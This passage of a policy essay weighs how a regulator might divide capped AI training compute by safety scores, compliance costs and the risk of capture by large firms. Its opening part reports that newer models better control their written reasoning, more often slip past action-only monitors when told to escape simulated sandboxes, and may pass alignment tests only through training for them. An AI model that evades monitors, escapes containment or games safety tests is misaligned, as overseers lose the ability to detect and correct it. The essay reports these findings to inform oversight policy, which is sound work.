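Scores would also go out of date quickly. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, checking its actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release and tracks how easily such monitors can catch them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. Newer models solve more hard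 problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A developer that earned a high mark for monitoring in January might therefore deserve a lower one in September, even if it had changed only its model. Two developers with identical monitoring systems might also deserve different marks. An annual score would not reflect changes during the year, so the regulator would have to reassess monitoring whenever a developer trained a substantially more capable model.

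Capabilities are hard to measure precisely at the frontier, even though far more work has gone into measuring them than into measuring safety. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found that such abilities were getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

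ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 12 hours could mean anything from 5 to 28. The rate of improvement was much more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. For a regulator, this suggests that comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute levels when all are given the same test. This is a reason to prefer weighting, which uses only comparisons, to a threshold, which requires the absolute level to be accurate.

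Ajeya Cotra of METR is doubtful about the whole exercise for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra finds companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove, and thinks the field most needs far more published evidence. Assessors should publish their evidence too, so that outsiders can judge whether they did a good job.

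If Cotra is right, a regulator in 2026 couldn't justify a score of 0.6 rather than 0.7 for control of a dangerous model. But it could check whether a developer had published the evidence that would make better scoring possible, or had given outside investigators the access they asked for.

### A factual minimum with a small bonus

Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter. Similarly, a regulator dividing an allowance could use checkable facts to decide which developers are eligible, and let harder judgments affect only part of each developer's share.

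For example, the minimum might require that a developer reported incidents on time, let outsiders attempt a break-in, closed the holes they found, and kept records of everyone who accessed its model weights. Assessors would seldom disagree about these, so few developers would fail by mistake. The developers that passed would divide the allowance in proportion to

b × (1 + k × q)

where k determines how much the score matters. At k = 0 this is an ordinary pass-fail rule. As k grows, the result approaches the fully weighted division among the developers that passed.

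Suppose k is 0.2 and the small developer fails the minimum. The large developer then gets 63.7 units and the middle one 36.3. If the middle developer's score rose by 0.1, it would gain about 0.4 units, and if an error lowered its score by 0.1, it would lose about the same amount. That is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, so the bonus would still be worth earning. But each dispute over a score would involve less than a seventh as much compute as under full weighting.

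Coarse scores could be grouped into bands, such as gold, silver and bronze, but each boundary between bands would be another threshold, and a developer just below one would have good reason to contest its score. A continuous bonus with a small k avoids this problem.

A developer could meet every factual requirement and still train a dangerous model, so the regulator would need a separate power to stop a particular training run. That power would need the burden of proof and time limits that Rasser proposes for restrictions on models.

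### Graded penalties and deposits

The regulator could instead give every eligible developer its base share and deduct a fixed part for each breach. If the middle developer lost a fifth of its 37.5 units for falling below a standard, rather than all of them, a 16 percent chance of error would make it lose 1.2 units a year on average instead of six. Officials would probably also be more willing to impose the smaller penalty, as EPA's experience with partial penalties suggests, and could keep full withdrawal for the worst cases.

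Small deductions are a poor response to some failures. If the small developer lost a fifth of its 20 units for leaving its weights unprotected, it would keep 16, or 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for a very large training run, and the resulting model might easily be stolen. For a failure like that, the regulator should restrict what the developer may train until it fixes the problem, whatever the size of its share. Deductions suit late reports, missed audits and slow repairs. They should grow the longer a breach lasts, so that a rich developer can't just accept the loss and let the breach continue.

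Bornstein and Bedi suggest that an AI company pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model has caused no safety problems after a set period. A regulator could take the deposit in compute instead, holding back 10 percent of each developer's share and releasing it later. To avoid rewarding developers for hiding incidents, it could return the deposit to any developer that reported its incidents promptly and fixed their causes, regardless of how many incidents it had.

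A regulator could test the scores before making much compute depend on them. Two panels with the same access could grade every developer separately, and the regulator could publish how far apart their scores were. If the scores often differed by 0.2, k should stay close to zero. If they were usually within 0.05 of each other, and developers with higher scores later had fewer thefts and escapes, the regulator would have good reason to raise k.

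## Compliance costs, small developers and the influence of established firms

Even a regulator with perfectly accurate safety scores could favour large developers, because meeting the same condition takes up more of a small developer's budget. Large developers also have more influence over the conditions. Estimates of what AI safety rules cost are rough, and the best measurements of how strict rules affect small firms come from privacy law.

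### Fixed costs and costs that grow with compute

Some compliance costs are fixed, so they are about the same for a small developer as for a large one. A developer needs a safety team, a secure building, an auditor and lawyers whether it trains one model a year or twenty. Other costs, such as the chips used to test models and monitor them after deployment, grow with the developer's compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed costs are $20 million a year and that testing and monitoring take another 2 percent of the compute budget.

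| Annual compute budget | Fixed cost | Fixed cost as a share of budget | Testing and monitoring | Total as a share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | 1% | $40 million | 3% |
| $250 million | $20 million | 8% | $5 million | 10% |
| $50 million | $20 million | 40% | $1 million | 42% |

The compliance burden, as a share of a developer's compute budget, is F ÷ B + v, where F is the fixed annual cost, B is the annual compute budget and v is the cost that grows with compute, as a share of B. With these numbers, a developer would have to spend at least $667 million a year on compute to keep the burden at or below 5 percent.

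A small company may also pay more for the same work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a privacy risk assessment that California now requires of many businesses. The state's economists expected the assessment to take 120 hours in the first year, which costs $6,768 at in-house wages. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants, for $17,760.

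A cap would make compute more valuable, so a developer with a guaranteed share could more easily raise the money for compliance. But a new entrant would have to spend most of that money before knowing whether it would get a share, while an established firm already has the staff and facilities. The regulator could reduce this risk by reserving compute for any entrant with a credible compliance plan and releasing it once the entrant passes inspection.

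### What evaluations, audits and security cost

Official estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules mostly cover paperwork. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about $33,000 at the hourly wage that California's economists used for lawyers. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said the estimate was much too low. They had an interest in saying so, but official estimates are often inaccurate. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

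The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of evaluating and documenting a general-purpose model under the strictest version of the EU AI Act then under discussion. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, assumed that each developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation costing €100,000 or more, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The €360,000 figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the Act.

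| Training compute | Total investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the compliance cost less than doubles, so nearly all of that cost is effectively fixed.

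The Future Society used these results to argue for stricter rules, and its assumptions make the percentages look small. It counts the full price of buying chips and assumes a staff cost of €41 million for every model, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. If a developer spent only €5 million on staff for a 10^24 FLOP model, its total investment would be about €24 million, and compliance would be 3.4 percent of that. The estimate also predates models that can work alone for hours, which probably take more people to test.

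Nobody yet knows what a compulsory safety audit of a frontier developer will cost. The first US law to require one, described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The first audits aren't due until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that there are few qualified auditors (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This shortage could make early audits expensive.

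High security is probably the biggest expense, but there appears to be no published figure for the cost of reaching each of RAND's five security levels. RAND warned that adequate security would require much more investment than developers were on course to make. It derived the levels from 38 ways to attack a developer, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first attempt at a detailed standard, defines the top level, SL5, as being for systems that could plausibly thwart priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. In an undated talk, *Security*, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3.

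The Future Society's figures come to about €1 million per model, excluding security upgrades. A fixed cost of $20 million a year is therefore plausible only if the conditions include strong security, so the burden on small developers would depend largely on the level of security the regulator requires.

Newcomers have one advantage in meeting security standards. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that security is simpler and cheaper to build into a data centre from the start than to add later. An incumbent with ten older sites could face a large bill for rebuilding them, while an entrant could choose a new building that already meets the standard.

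### What privacy law did to small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media buttons. They visited more than 27,000 popular sites repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after GDPR took effect, the number of links between sites and vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their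 earlier levels overall, though advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated.

In this case, small vendors lost market share because of their customers' choices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large vendors because their products were better or because they seemed a smaller legal risk. The study measured market shares, not prices or compliance costs. It also had no clean comparison group of unaffected sites, so the sudden change in May is better evidence of the law's effect than the slow recovery afterwards. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to small vendors partly because they saw nobody enforcing the law.

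The effect on mobile apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. Joel Waldfogel, who co-wrote the paper, says in the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* that the disappearances were not a big deal because those apps had few users.

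The loss of new apps mattered more. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40 percent, which suggests that GDPR didn't discourage only bad ideas. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts also removes many of the successes. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. GDPR covered any app with European users, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison, and some of the decline may have had other causes.

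The GDPR percentages probably don't apply to AI. An app developer might abandon a hobby project over a few thousand euros, while anyone training a large model already spends millions. GDPR also reduced many apps' income by restricting targeted advertising, whereas safety conditions would mainly add costs.

The losses from discouraged entry are more likely to recur under a compute allowance. A regulator could count the developers that fail its inspections but not the ones that decide not to apply, and nobody can predict which of those would have found a safer way to train models. Customers might also behave as websites did and choose a large developer because it seems less likely to lose its share.

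The harm to small developers could last longer under a cap. Small web vendors could win back customers in 2018 because no law limited the number of vendors a site could use. If a small AI developer gave up its compute, other developers would get it, and a regulator that based shares on past use would have no reason to give it back.

### Is compliance minor beside the cost of training?

Belfield responded to worries about compliance costs by arguing that frontier training is already so expensive that compliance adds little. That seems right for the leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. For a company that spends $2 billion a year on compute, $20 million in compliance costs would be a minor expense.

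The reply is much weaker for a company just below the frontier. In the illustration, a developer with $250 million for compute would lose 10 percent of it to compliance while trying to catch competitors that lose 3 percent. Such companies don't always object to safety rules, though. When the EU published a voluntary code for following the AI Act in 2025, the French developer Mistral signed it and the far larger Meta refused, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Mistral's signature doesn't prove that compliance was cheap, since developers that refused the code still had to obey the Act, perhaps at greater expense. An exception in the code also helps smaller firms. The code normally requires outside evaluators, but a developer that can't find qualified ones may go without, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International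 Studies.

Academic groups could not pay $20 million, since few have anything close to $20 million worth of compute. Current laws deal with this by exempting them. New York's RAISE Act, for example, exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026)).

Security conditions are poorly suited to developers that publish their model weights. These developers have good reason to guard their weights until testing is finished, but requiring them to do so permanently would amount to a ban on open release. If the requirement ended on publication, open developers would save money on security, and the public would have no way to recall a dangerous model. Incident reporting also suits them poorly because, as Khan notes, a developer can't observe what happens to a model that other people run.

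California lawmakers chose to treat open and closed developers alike. *SB 53 FAQs*, a forum post about a draft of the law, explains that a large open-source developer would have to publish a safety policy, describe each frontier model it releases, and report critical incidents. A compute regulator could instead require less security from open developers and more testing before release, including tests of whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards. The total cost might be similar.

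### Size tiers

The commonest way to protect small developers is to apply the expensive duties only to big ones.

| Law or bill | Size at which the stricter duties begin | An expensive duty at that size |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million a year | Publishing and following a safety framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Yearly outside audit, from 2028 |
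| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years | Yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over three years | Review by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the July text by the U.S. House of Representatives. The state laws apply only to developers of frontier models, which in California and New York means models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Very few companies meet that threshold. CSIS found only three models above it in a list of compute estimates from May 2026, from two developers, OpenAI and xAI. The list leaves out models with no compute estimate.

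The law firm ZwillGen notes that some of SB 53's duties apply to all frontier developers, including smaller ones, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists incident reporting among these duties. This division is sensible because reporting a theft costs little and a small company's stolen model can do as much harm as a large one's.

Tiers based on revenue can miss large developers. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI but sold nothing would not count as large under the state laws, or under the FRONTIER Act, which requires a company to meet both of its tests. A compute regulator could avoid this problem by basing the tiers on the size of each developer's share, which it would already know.

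Compliance costs jump at the boundary of any tier. If crossing it added $20 million a year, a developer just below it might put off growing or split itself in two. The FRONTIER Act makes such avoidance harder by adding up three years of figures and including affiliated companies. A regulator could also increase the duties gradually with a developer's share, for example by requiring an audit every third year from a developer with a small share and every year from one with a large share.

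### Public testing, shared buildings and reserved compute

Size tiers save small developers money by asking less of them. Public spending could lower the cost without lowering the standard.

The government could carry out the evaluations itself. Khan thinks this deserves serious consideration, because the United States has only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them without waiting for a private auditing industry to develop. Government evaluation would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. The draft Great American AI Act, which Khan discusses, implies funding of about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute. Khan expects expert staff to be a tighter constraint than computing power, since running tests takes far less compute than training.

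Developers could pay for the testing through a levy on compute, which would make each developer's cost proportional to its allowance instead of fixed. If testing cost $100 million and the national allowance were 100 units, the levy would be $1 million a unit. A developer with 50 units would pay $50 million and one with a single unit would pay $1 million. The regulator's income wouldn't depend on which developers passed, as long as the regulator reallocated any compute it withheld.

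Small developers could also share the cost of security by renting space in a data centre that an assessor had already certified. The tenants would split the cost of guards, alarms and secure servers. CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned under SB 53 to support AI research and safety testing, could host them if it met a high enough standard. Each developer would still have to vet its own staff and control who can copy its weights. A building that held ten companies' models would be an attractive target. The landlord might also be a cloud company with a competing model, so the regulator would need rules to stop it from spying on tenants or favouring its own projects.

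A set-aside of compute for entrants solves a different problem, since an entrant that meets every safety condition still can't train a model without a share of the allowance. Unlike the refrigerant set-aside, it should consist of a few large awards, and the recipients would need to meet the safety conditions and be given help with the cost. Otherwise the regulator would give a lot of compute to the developers least able to protect the models they trained with it.

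### Why exemptions are harder under a cap

Exempting small developers from an ordinary safety law takes nothing away from anyone else, but under a cap, exempt developers still use part of the national allowance, leaving less for others.

Suppose the allowance is 10^27 FLOP a year and the regulator doesn't count compute used by developers that use less than 10^24. If 200 exempt developers each use nearly that much, they take up about a fifth of the allowance. A thousand of them would take up almost all of it, and the country would break its treaty limit once other developers used the little that was left. Large developers would also try to divide their work among small companies to get the exemption.

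The regulator could subtract an estimate of exempt use before dividing up the rest of the allowance, but the estimate would have to be accurate, and any growth in exempt use would reduce other developers' shares. A better solution is to exempt small users, such as universities, from expensive duties like audits while still counting their compute. They would also need small allocations of their own, or large companies could outbid them for compute.

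Exemptions for safety work raise the same difficulty. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers leave out of their compute totals any work they do only to reduce risks to society, if they can justify this to an auditor. That works well when the total only determines which rules apply. Under a cap, safety tests still use chips, so the regulator would have to reserve compute for them.

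### Theories of how firms shape regulation

*The Theory of Economic Regulation*, by the economist George Stigler (1971), is the classic account of why regulation may favour established firms. Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries obtain their own regulation, and regulators run that regulation mainly for the industry's benefit. Each firm has a lot to gain from a favourable rule and so follows it closely, while each voter loses too little to notice. The benefits that Stigler said firms want from the state include subsidies, help in fixing prices, protection from substitute products and control over the entry of new competitors.

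A compute cap would limit entry by design, so Stigler's theory predicts that incumbents would try hard to influence who gets in. They would prefer safety conditions that they already meet and that newcomers would find expensive.

Small firms sometimes do better than large ones in Stigler's account, because they have votes and sympathetic legislators too. His example was the United States' 1959 limit on oil imports, which let the smallest refineries import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 percent. Political pressure could similarly lead to a generous compute set-aside for small developers, regardless of their safety practices.

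*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Kevin Wei and three co-authors, draws on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts mostly feared that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 control of information that policymakers need. The study records what experts believed about companies' influence and didn't measure how far that influence had changed any law. It is most useful for showing regulators where to look for influence, much of which takes place before anyone drafts a rule.

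Established firms can exert influence through technical standards. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, published guidelines for measuring training compute. Casper and colleagues say the guidelines would leave out repeated computations and abandoned versions of a model, and object that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. Under a cap, the companies that run the most experiments could use a great deal of compute without it counting against their shares.

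### What large developers asked for in 2026

In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out the federal law the company wanted. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect unreleased weights and hire an outside auditor every year. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also wanted to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups and to keep the law from locking in today's industry structure.

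In a commentary on the proposal, Khan finds that OpenAI promises to protect start-ups without explaining how. The audit and the evaluation would still be a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. How much harm this did would depend on the threshold and on who paid, and OpenAI specified neither.

Khan is more concerned about who would write the tests. OpenAI proposed that CAISI work with developers on its methods for measuring dangerous progress, using measurements the developers supply. Khan argues that a neutral law is in effect an industry regime if the industry writes the benchmarks it relies on. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies it evaluates, and OpenAI proposed no rules to manage the conflicts of interest. This objection would be stronger if test results determined shares of compute.

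But OpenAI's proposal looks more like an attempt to keep regulation light than to shut out competitors. A company that wanted to keep rivals out would presumably want an evaluator that could block releases. Khan reports that eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. That would raise the cost of entry, but it would also bind Anthropic, which had to switch off two of its models that same week.

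Large companies have fought binding rules, which is hard to explain if such rules mainly protect them. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, and that legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The industry had also strongly opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that was vetoed. AI companies have pressed for a federal law that would block state AI laws altogether, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

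Their opposition isn't uniform. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, even though it requires yearly audits. One possible reason is that these audits, like those in the FRONTIER Act, check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework.

So far, the experts whom Wei and co-authors interviewed seem more accurate than Stigler, because large developers have mostly tried to keep the rules weak. A cap could change that. At present, a strict rule imposes costs on every large developer and rarely gives any of them a rival's business. If compute withheld from one developer went to others, companies that now oppose demanding audits might start to lobby for them, as long as they could influence what the auditors looked for.

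This affects who should run the scheme. RAND has described several ways to enforce AI security standards, including a government regulator and an industry consortium that certifies its members. A consortium could work quickly and would have the necessary expertise, but under a cap its members would be deciding whether newcomers could take part of their compute. Khan accepts that developers must contribute technical knowledge, and suggests that the government publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Before adopting a condition, the regulator could also publish which developers would meet it. If only the companies that had asked for the condition could meet it, the regulator would need good evidence that the condition made models safer.
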